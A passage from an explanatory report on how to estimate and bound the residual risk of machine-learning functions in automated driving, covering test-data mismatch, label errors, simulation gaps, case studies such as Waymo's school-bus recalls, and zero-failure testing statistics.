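Burton and Herd consider an earlier safety argument convincing for a simple learned function used in chassis control. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes the joint project by Fraunhofer and Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, a classifier uses it to decide whether the road is dry, and the chassis control adapts to the likely grip. The classifier must not report "dry" on a road that is not dry, a safety requirement at the second-lowest of ISO 26262's four grades. Because the opposite error only makes the car's control more cautious than necessary, the system chooses "not dry" when predictions conflict.

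The classifier learns typical sound patterns, called prototypes, and measures how far a new sound lies from the prototype for a dry road. If the distance is below a threshold, it classifies the road as dry. Engineers could check that the prototypes looked plausible. They also found no region where a slight change in the sound drastically changed the result, so they needed far fewer road tests to cover factors such as tread depth. A pedestrian detector based on a deep network has neither advantage.

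This weakens the premises but does not remove them. The properties of tyres, road surfaces and sound transmission still had more combinations than the engineers could test. They used expert judgement to reduce the number, for instance by testing only the smallest and largest tyre dimensions. They accepted that unknown triggering events were possible, and found that the method generalised poorly to completely new types of road surface.

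Burton and colleagues report no failure rate and leave open what statistical performance should be required of such a classifier. Their argument relies more on understanding how the function works than on λ. It may well justify confidence, but it cannot show that the assurance gap is zero, because it contains no numerical estimate to compare with the achieved risk. The team judged the argument convincing and recommended an assessment by a qualified third party.

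### What a formal proof leaves open

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined set, so it seems to avoid sampling. For neural networks, Burton and Herd describe methods that exhaustively examine the neighbourhood of a sample. Such a method might prove that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel makes the detector miss the pedestrian in a particular image. The proof covers every variation in that neighbourhood, so there is no sampling error within it.

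The same difficulties remain for inputs the proof does not cover. The choice of images around which to prove the property rests on assumptions about what the camera will see. Rain can change a pixel by more than the two brightness levels the proof allows, so the proof may be of little use for images taken in rain. Burton and Herd also report that these methods do not scale well and may be realistic only for a small part of the input space or a simplified version of it.

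Even a proof that the function meets the complete safety contract would not cover encounters that violate the assumptions A, such as those with a muddy lens, or harm that occurs even though the function satisfies the guarantees G.

### Achieved risk is never directly observed

Engineers cannot wait and calculate the gap afterwards when failures are rare, because operation does not reveal the achieved risk. A thousand cars that each drive 400 hours a year and meet a pedestrian in their path once every 50 hours have 8,000 encounters a year. Their detectors would miss about three pedestrians at the achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000 and two at the tolerable risk of 2.5 in 10,000. When three misses are expected, one or five can easily occur by chance, so a year's record cannot show whether the function is acceptable.

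Most of these misses also go unrecorded. Under the earlier assumptions, one in 50 causes a serious injury, or about one such injury in 17 years. The rest are recorded only if a driver or another sensor notices them. A larger fleet produces more data, but the software and the traffic may change before there is enough.

Over the life of a fleet, the detector will fail on a definite share of its encounters, even if nobody ever learns what that share is. The share is worth defining because an estimate of it can be wrong, and pedestrians bear the consequences. Fleet records provide only another estimate, which can contain its own errors. Delseny and colleagues come close to arguing that a quantity nobody can observe is not worth defining. They regard estimates from repeated trials as intractable for rare events, and they prefer to treat probability as a tool for building certification arguments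 instead of an intrinsic property of the world. That is a reasonable position on what an engineer's number means, but it does not change how often the detector fails.

### The gap as a sum of four differences

Between the measured failure rate and the achieved risk lie three intermediate values. The expected measurement is the average λ over endlessly many test sets with the same mix of conditions and the same measuring method. The real failure probability on the test mix replaces the substitute with the guarantee itself. The risk at release applies the ODD's own input distribution instead of the test mix. Subtracting each value from the next gives four differences:

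achieved risk − λ = sampling + measurement + test mix + change over time

- Sampling is the expected measurement minus λ.
- Measurement is the real failure probability on the test mix minus the expected measurement.
- Test mix is the risk at release minus the real failure probability on the test mix.
- Change over time is the achieved risk in the period of interest minus the risk at release.

The equation holds exactly because the intermediate values cancel. If the estimated risk is λ, the sum is the assurance gap. Measurement includes any effect of testing on the wrong equipment. Burton and Herd mention that a network may behave differently on the vehicle's hardware, for instance because engineers have removed parts of the network to save memory or because the processor calculates with lower precision.

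Suppose that developers of the pedestrian detector collect most of their test encounters by day.

| Condition | Share in the ODD | Share in the test set | Failure probability | Contribution to expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dry night | 18% | 9.5% | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| All conditions | 100% | 100% | | 0.00019 |

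With perfect measurement, the expected estimate is 1.9 in 10,000. This is below the tolerable risk of 2.5 in 10,000, so the detector passes, although its achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000 is above the limit. Every failure probability in the table is correct, so the error comes entirely from the shares.

More data of the same kind make matters worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In a test set of 100,000 encounters, the developers expect about 19 failures and allow 25, so roughly 7 per cent of such test sets would by luck contain enough failures to reject the detector. With a million encounters in the same mix, that chance practically disappears.

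The other differences also affect the estimate. Suppose the annotators overlook one in ten of the pedestrians whom the model misses, so those failures never appear in the count. In one test set of 100,000 encounters, the testers then count 15 failures, so λ is 1.5 in 10,000.

| Difference | Calculation, per 10,000 encounters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.7 − 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Measurement | 1.9 − 1.7 | 0.2 |
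| Test mix | 3.7 − 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Change over time | 3.7 − 3.7 | 0 |
| Assurance gap | 3.7 − 1.5 | 2.2 |

The last difference is zero only while conditions stay as they were at release. If the owners later drive more on rainy nights, raising these from 2 to 3 per cent of encounters and lowering dry nights to 17 per cent, the achieved risk becomes 4.65 in 10,000 without any change to the model.

Any of the four values can be negative, so they can cancel. A test set with too many rainy nights might compensate for poor annotation and produce an accurate estimate by accident. Correcting only the annotation would then make the estimate inaccurate. Agreement between λ and later experience is therefore weak evidence that the test method was sound.

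### Which parts engineers can quantify

Burton and Herd classify such uncertainties using a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. They quote her as saying, in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2012), that a probability is measurable only if one knows both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. The first four levels of the hierarchy describe how far a situation is from meeting these conditions.

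| Dow's level | What is uncertain | In the pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes vary by chance | Identical test programmes produce 15 failures one time and 22 the next |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a value | The confidence interval around λ |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test set contains enough rainy nights, and whether the annotations reflect the guarantee |
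| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure behind the evidence | Whether the list of conditions omits something that causes failures |

Sampling error belongs to levels 1 and 2, and statistical methods handle it well. Taking a hundred times as many independent samples reduces the typical sampling error to a tenth. Statistical methods can also partly handle measurement error, because developers can have experts annotate some of the images again and count the mistakes. Level 3 includes the question of whether a substitute measure such as robustness predicts that the function keeps its guarantees, and counting more images doesn't answer it.

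Engineers can also quantify the effect of the test mix if the list of conditions is complete. With daytime fixed at 80 per cent of encounters, the example's detector meets its criterion only if rainy nights make up less than about 0.74 per cent. If engineers know only that the share lies between 0.5 and 3 per cent, they can calculate that the risk lies between 2.3 and 4.65 in 10,000. That range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, so they next need a more precise estimate of the share of rainy nights.

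This calculation is impossible for a condition nobody has listed. If the detector fails when wet asphalt reflects a shop sign, the example has no row for that condition, and so no share or failure probability. Burton and Herd place the definition of a pedestrian at level 4 for the same reason, since any description of everyone who might walk into the road is qualitative and may omit someone. They suggest restricting the environment, collecting observations in service, and simplifying the requirement so that the function detects every obstacle, human or not. Change over time often poses the same problem, because nobody can look up how often a future kind of vehicle will appear.

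In *Uncertainty*, Dow (2016) traces a long dispute in economics to the habit of treating uncertainty as a shortfall from full information that can be quantified. The four-part sum treats uncertainty the same way, because it assumes that a complete input distribution exists and that engineers lack part of it. The sum is useful for locating errors, but including a term for change over time does not make that term measurable.

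Burton and Herd rate the severity of uncertainty at each level on a scale from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Uncertainty is mild when engineers have enough information for a precise judgement. They would have high confidence in an assurance argument only if uncertainty were no worse than mild at all four levels. A narrow confidence interval meets this condition at level 2 but does not address levels 3 and 4, where they consider the assurance gap particularly sensitive.

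They concluded that a convincing argument for acceptably low residual risk may be possible if the environment is poorly understood but the function's behaviour is well understood, or if an opaque network performs a simple, well-defined task. They considered such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if environment, task and function are all highly uncertain. Their position paper from the same year, *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as continuous scales, which allows for many functions between tyre noise and city traffic.

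## Where the difference comes from and how large it has been

Only experience can show the size of the errors caused by measurement, the mix of test cases and change over time. Most of the evidence compares a model's accuracy on one set of data with its accuracy on another. Some studies record dangerous behaviour, usually of a simulated car or a scale-model car in a laboratory. Evidence that links a wrong estimate to an injury is even rarer.

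### Test data that do not match operation

The best-known measurement comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. They repeated the original procedure, taking 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid annotators the same instructions. They built a second test set of 2,000 images the same way for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

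For a safety claim, the change in the error rate matters more than the change in accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, which means its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to a difference between the old and new images. When they kept only the easiest of their new candidate images, the models recovered their original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves the measured accuracy by only about one point either way. The results also did not fit the explanation that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. The newest models should then have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and the better models lost less.

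A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the ImageNet drop came from matching the new test set to the old one by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that a picture showed the named object. With few annotators per image, some pictures get a high share by luck, so a set chosen for high shares can be harder than it looks. After the researchers measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The old test set still overstated the models' accuracy on new images, but by about a third of the original figure.

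In driving datasets, recordings of the same street can end up in both the training and test data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIMv1, a benchmark in which a planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the car. A score out of 100 rewards progress and penalises collisions, close approaches and leaving the road. In 89.6 per cent of the test scenes, the car was within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues divided the cities into separate districts for training and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2 per cent. They then trained four planners on each version of the data and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

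| Planner | Score, original training data | Score, separate districts | Scenes scoring zero, original | Scenes scoring zero, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates the effect of other differences between the two sets of training data. The loss beyond that in other models seems to come from remembering places. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models trained on the original data drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

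Scoring each model on its own test set, as is usual, would have hidden most of this. By that measure, the three planners with sensors lost 0.3 to 2.1 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets differ in difficulty.

Researchers disagree about whether planners memorise places. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found that DrivoR did no worse on a benchmark that partly uses computer-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists in rendered scenes.

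Whether the overlap is a fault depends on the ODD. If a robotaxi company serves only streets it has already recorded, the original test data may represent its operation fairly well until the road layout changes. For a car that people can drive anywhere, the same data make the risk look too low.

Developers can check whether the test scenarios match the target scenarios before they rely on road tests. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proposes a statistical comparison of learned descriptions of the two sets. If they differ moderately, engineers locate the difference and recalibrate the result. If they differ greatly, the procedure stops, presumably because weighting cannot account for situations that never occurred in the test drives.

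### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can make the measured failure rate wrong even when a test set contains the right images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mislabelled examples in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and paid annotators checked them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet at least 6 per cent were.

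Such label error rates are too high for estimating a small risk directly, though they matter little when a developer compares two classifiers that are each wrong a fifth of the time. The pedestrian detector in the worked example may miss 2.5 people in 10,000, whereas an error rate of 3.3 per cent means 330 wrong labels in 10,000. Even a perfect detector would appear to fail in 3.3 per cent of encounters. Annotators of driving data may well do better than that, but their error rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower before developers could learn much about the detector from the count of failures.

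In that example, the label errors make the risk look too high. They make it look too low when annotators overlook the same people as the model. Developers often find bad labels by rechecking the images on which the model and the label disagree. This stops correct model outputs from being counted as errors, but it leaves the dangerous mistakes, where the model and the annotators both missed a person.

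A label can also be correct but incomplete. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a screen and a mug, while the test set accepts only one as the answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) reports a suggestion from earlier work that the old and new ImageNet test sets contain different mixes of such images, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. If so, some of what looked like a mismatch between datasets was measurement error. None of these studies connects a wrong label to an accident.

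### Metrics that track safety poorly

Developers often report a score that is easy to compute instead of the rate at which the function breaks its guarantees. For object detectors the usual score is average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. It does not account for how dangerous a miss would be, so a parked car on a side street counts as much as a child in front of the bumper.

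Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such scores predict driving performance. They ran each of 16 detectors in a complete driving system in a simulated city, using a closed-loop test, in which the car's decisions affect what it meets next. Average precision predicted driving performance less well than a composite score that also rates errors in an object's position, size and speed. They also advised caution about relying only on newer metrics designed around the car's planner. A detector with a higher average precision may therefore be less safe than its rival, and the score does not measure the risk of either.

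Open-loop tests, which replay recordings regardless of what the car decides, can give good scores to a planner with no visual input. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a planner performed well on nuScenes, a common open-loop benchmark. Since the planner cannot see pedestrians to avoid them, a good score on that test is poor evidence of safety. Ego-MLP, a similar planner, failed outright in more than a quarter of the NAVSIMv1 scenes.

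An average score can hide risk even when the score includes collisions. On the separate districts, DrivoR's score fell by less than 4 per cent of its original value, but the share of scenes with complete failures doubled. In the remaining scenes, no planner's average score fell by more than 1.4 points. A developer assessing residual risk would want to know the share of failed scenes, and would also need to find out how many of those failures could hurt someone.

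The National Academies judge that much machine-learning research still evaluates models in isolation, and usually only for task accuracy. They ask for measures of robustness and safety, and for research on how these trade off against one another in a complete system.

### Simulation that does not transfer

Simulation lets developers test a car in encounters too dangerous to stage on a public road. The results are useful estimates only if the car behaves much the same in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulation with reality using a small indoor vehicle and a digital copy of it. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and then planned a path. The study also tested both systems in mixed reality, where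 the real vehicle drove while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. A run counted as a failure if the vehicle hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

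The simulator missed every failure of the depth-sensor system and predicted failures of the camera system that did not occur. On an easier course, neither system failed in any arrangement, so a developer who had tested only there would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

To find the cause of the difference in the first row, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real vehicle then completed all eight runs. Perception had caused the failures, which did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. The simulated vehicle also moved differently, with a left turning radius about 45 per cent too small, but this affected the outcome less.

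The experiment involved few runs and a toy-sized car. Even if the depth-sensor system were equally reliable in both settings, all four failures in the 16 runs would fall in the same setting about 8 per cent of the time. Repeated runs on a fixed course also do not show how often a road car would meet such a course. The experiment is good evidence that the error can go in either direction, but poor evidence of its typical size. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier study with a scaled vehicle, also found failures that appeared only in the real world.

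*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a more favourable result from tests with an automated car on a track. Engineers searched a simulator for dangerous encounters and then staged some of them. In the scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs, and in one of these it struck the pedestrian after repeatedly inching forward. Of the runs that simulation had rated safe or marginally safe, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track. The simulated distances were less reliable. In one scenario the simulator predicted that the car would pass 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but it passed at 1.94 metres. Simulation therefore helped the engineers find failures, but using its failure rate as the risk estimate would have been wrong for both groups of scenarios.

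*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports agreement between more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of trials with a physical vehicle. Perception deteriorated in the trials as the simulations had led the researchers to expect. However, the trials also supplied data for calibrating the simulator, so they are not an independent check. Even a simulator that correctly predicts that fog makes detection worse may not predict how many pedestrians the car will miss.

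Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that how realistic a simulator needs to be depends on what it is used to test. A simulator that is adequate for testing a car's path planning may be unsuitable for testing its camera perception, because simulated reflections and surface materials differ from real ones. The practitioners also use simulation to retest a network after compressing it to fit the car's hardware, so inaccuracies in the simulator can affect the check for errors caused by compression.

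### A published estimate and a result in the field

Few studies compare a developer's estimate with the performance of the same function in service. None of the driving studies from 2025 and 2026 described so far does this. Poh and colleagues compare results on recordings, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a model car, and *In the Driver's Seat* collects engineers' experience. The clearest comparison is older and comes from medicine.

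Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. The researchers used the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis.

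The estimate was far too optimistic for this hospital, but change over time is only one possible reason. Epic had developed the model on records from other health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015, and the two parties defined the onset of sepsis differently. Because place, time and labels all differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The study also did not measure harm. A doctor may recognise sepsis without an alert, and an alert for a patient already on antibiotics changes little. The closest measure is Wong and colleagues' count of the patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly. These 183 patients, 7 per cent of the 2,552 with sepsis, are roughly the group the model could have helped. The count does not show how many of them an alert would have saved, or whether false alarms drew attention away from other patients.

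The medical news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model and would recommend that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later identified another reason for optimistic figures. The Epic model performed much worse when the study counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act. A doctor's order for a sepsis blood test shows that the doctor suspects sepsis, so a model can score well by repeating what the staff already suspect.

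### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the investigation, rather than a figure from Waymo's own monitoring.

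Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December. Its cars had long been designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

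Waymo's list of things a car might meet clearly included school buses. The triggering condition was the combination of a stopped bus, a courtesy rule that had been harmless until then, and a new prediction method. Neither tests of the rule before August nor tests of the prediction method alone could have revealed it. The case also shows that developers themselves can cause change over time, since an estimate of residual risk from July would have described software that no longer ran on the road in October.

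Engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", but the violations continued. The Austin school district had listed 19 by 20 November, according to the regulator's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). A twentieth had occurred by 1 December, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News). *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (Fox 7 Austin) dates four more to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

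A single cause does not explain those counts. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 Austin incidents were not among them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has partly explained the incident of 12 January. According to the preliminary findings in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, should have resolved the question but wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the extended stop arms.

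In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour trial. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A trial that short can reveal a gross fault but will probably miss a rare one. If a car passes illegally once in 1,000 encounters, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred staged encounters will show no failure.

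In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The inquiry does not establish that the remedy failed, and more driving may explain some of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times.

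Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a reliable failure rate from these incidents. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, a post on the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), notes that NHTSA's summary treats the total count as confidential. The only figure for encounters is in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), which quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars handle "thousands" a week across the country. Blad also counts nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which with Austin's 24 makes 33 over roughly 20 school weeks or more. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, the rate is between 2 and 8 in 10,000 encounters. It is probably higher where buses carry cameras, because the violations come from two school districts and the encounters from the whole country. Waymo has published no estimate from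 before the August release to compare with this rate, so the assurance gap remains unknown.

The recall report states that no collision resulted from the fault, and the NTSB found none on 12 January. The violations are therefore evidence of dangerous behaviour but not of injury. In a separate event on 23 January, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and she suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, as quoted by Blad, the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour. If that is right, a count of perception errors would not include the one event in which a child was hurt. NHTSA is examining whether the car should already have been driving differently near a school.

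Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads but did not stop. The construction-zone weakness may have been present for much longer than the school-bus one, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers software dating back to March 2022. The report lists one event on 11 April, five on 19 April in Phoenix and seven on 18 May near San Francisco. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures for closed ramps. In May, the cars instead entered the roadworks by driving between cones.

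Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a road closure, every other car that comes past is likely to make the same mistake. The thirteen events on three days are therefore not independent, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were would be much too narrow.

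## Conservative bounds from test data

A developer who wants to make a conservative claim from test data can start by reporting an upper confidence bound on the failure rate instead of the measured rate. The bound accounts for chance variation in the sample. It accounts for an unrepresentative mix of test cases, measurement errors or changes over time only if the developer adds further assumptions.

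### From a measured rate to an upper bound

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector run 40,000 test encounters, in the mix with too few rainy nights, and count 8 misses. The measured failure rate λ is 2.0 in 10,000, below the tolerable 2.5. But a worse detector could have missed only 8 pedestrians by luck. For 95 per cent confidence, the developers therefore look for the failure probability at which the chance of 8 or fewer misses is 5 per cent.

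If a function with a small failure probability p goes through n independent tests, the number of failures follows, almost exactly, a Poisson distribution with mean m = n × p. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!)

The upper bound is the value of p at which this expression equals 0.05. For 8 failures, m is 14.43, so the bound is 14.43 / 40,000, or 3.6 in 10,000. This exceeds the limit of 2.5 in 10,000, so the detector does not meet the requirement.

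| Failures observed | m at 95% confidence | Tests needed to show at most 2.5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 25,200 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 36,600 |
| 8 | 14.43 | 57,700 |

The 95 per cent applies to the method rather than to this particular detector. If many teams calculated bounds this way, at most 5 per cent of them would get a bound below the true value. Betschinske and colleagues point out that such a test limits how often an unacceptable system passes by chance, but does not measure how good the system is. Calculating the probability that this detector is safe enough also requires a prior belief.

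### The zero-failure rule

With no failures, the expression reduces to e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After n failure-free tests, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 3/n. Betschinske and colleagues give the ISO 21448 version of the same reasoning for distance, in which the required failure-free distance is −ln(α) divided by the tolerable failure rate per kilometre, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose failure rate equals the tolerable rate.

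If the benchmark is one collision per 3.85 million km, developers have to drive about 11.5 million km (2.996 × 3.85 million) without a collision before they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system is no worse. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h for eight hours a day would need 288 days to cover that distance.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. At the 67 per cent confidence level in its example, 4.3 million km would be enough, while 99 per cent would require 17.7 million km. Betschinske and colleagues give the ratio of the two distances as 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2. They warn that others may interpret an unjustified reduction in the confidence level as negligence.

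Good systems can often fail the test. A system with half the tolerable failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the distance without a failure, and even one with a tenth of the tolerable rate fails the test about one time in four.

Developers have to choose the test distance and the permitted number of failures beforehand. If a team responds to a failure by extending the test to 18.3 million km, the distance for one permitted failure in the table, an unacceptable system becomes more likely to pass. A system exactly at the limit would pass the original test 5 per cent of the time and the extended procedure 7.6 per cent of the time, and each further extension raises the figure.

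In the statistician Abraham Wald's version of a sequential test, testers compare how well two hypothetical failure rates fit the data so far, stop if one fits sufficiently better, and otherwise continue. The benefit is that a failure doesn't force a restart. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99 per cent confidence, such a test could require less driving than the shortest zero-failure test only if developers accepted a chance of more than about 92 per cent of rejecting a system that meets the better of the two rates. They also found a published application that used the acceptable rate as the better rate and an unacceptable one as the worse. It required less driving, but it no longer limited the chance of passing unacceptable systems whose failure rates fell between the two.

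### Limits that testing cannot reach

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as a threshold for deploying aircraft. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

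Two papers from 1993 established this as a general limit on what tests can show about software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that neither direct testing nor models of how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs could avoid the enormous test times. Combining several separately written programs did not help, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take just as long. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined other kinds of evidence and reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that an assessor without strong prior beliefs can give a program that has run for some time without failure only about an even chance of running as long again.

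These results apply to very low limits, and testing can still demonstrate less strict ones. For robots that handle objects, He et al. give a threshold of 10⁻⁴ failures per item. Handling 30,000 items without a failure would demonstrate that, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds per item.

The car is somewhere between the two. The invented limit of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour would require 30 million hours without one. If one miss in 50 causes such an injury, developers can count misses instead and need only 600,000 hours without a miss. But Betschinske and colleagues note that this conversion includes no confidence level for the probabilities it uses. If one miss in 25 actually causes an injury, the calculated bound on harm is half what it should be.

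Those 600,000 hours contain about 12,000 encounters with pedestrians. Developers can test that many much faster with recordings, staged encounters or simulation. In that case, they choose the mix of encounters themselves, and the confidence bound holds only for that mix.

### Correcting the bound for the test mix

The pooled bound of 3.6 in 10,000 is below the detector's achieved risk of 3.7 in 10,000 because it bounds the failure probability on the test mix, which is only about 1.9 in 10,000. The developers counted 8 failures, and a detector of this quality would average 7.5 in such a test set, so luck did not cause the shortfall.

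The detector still fails this test because its bound, 3.6 in 10,000, is above the limit. With ten times as many encounters in the same mix and the expected 75 failures, the bound falls to 2.3 in 10,000 and the detector passes. Zero-failure testing has the same weakness. If the encounters followed the mix in the ODD, this detector would have about a 1 per cent chance of passing a zero-failure test of 12,000 encounters. With the developers' mix, the chance is 11 per cent, although the method is supposed to keep it to at most 5 per cent even for a detector exactly at the limit.

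One correction is to bound each condition separately and weight the bounds by how often each condition occurs in the ODD. If three bounds each have 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be up to 15 per cent. The developers therefore divide a total error allowance of 5 per cent equally among the bounds. This requires 98.3 per cent confidence for each bound and gives at least 95 per cent confidence that all three hold. ISO 21448 allows the same step when developers estimate separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the function fails in it.

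| Condition | Tests | Failures | Upper bound at 98.3%, per 10,000 | Share in the ODD | Contribution, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 36,000 | 4 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Dry night | 3,800 | 2 | 20.4 | 18% | 3.7 |
| Rainy night | 200 | 2 | 382 | 2% | 7.6 |
| All conditions | 40,000 | 8 | | 100% | 13.7 |

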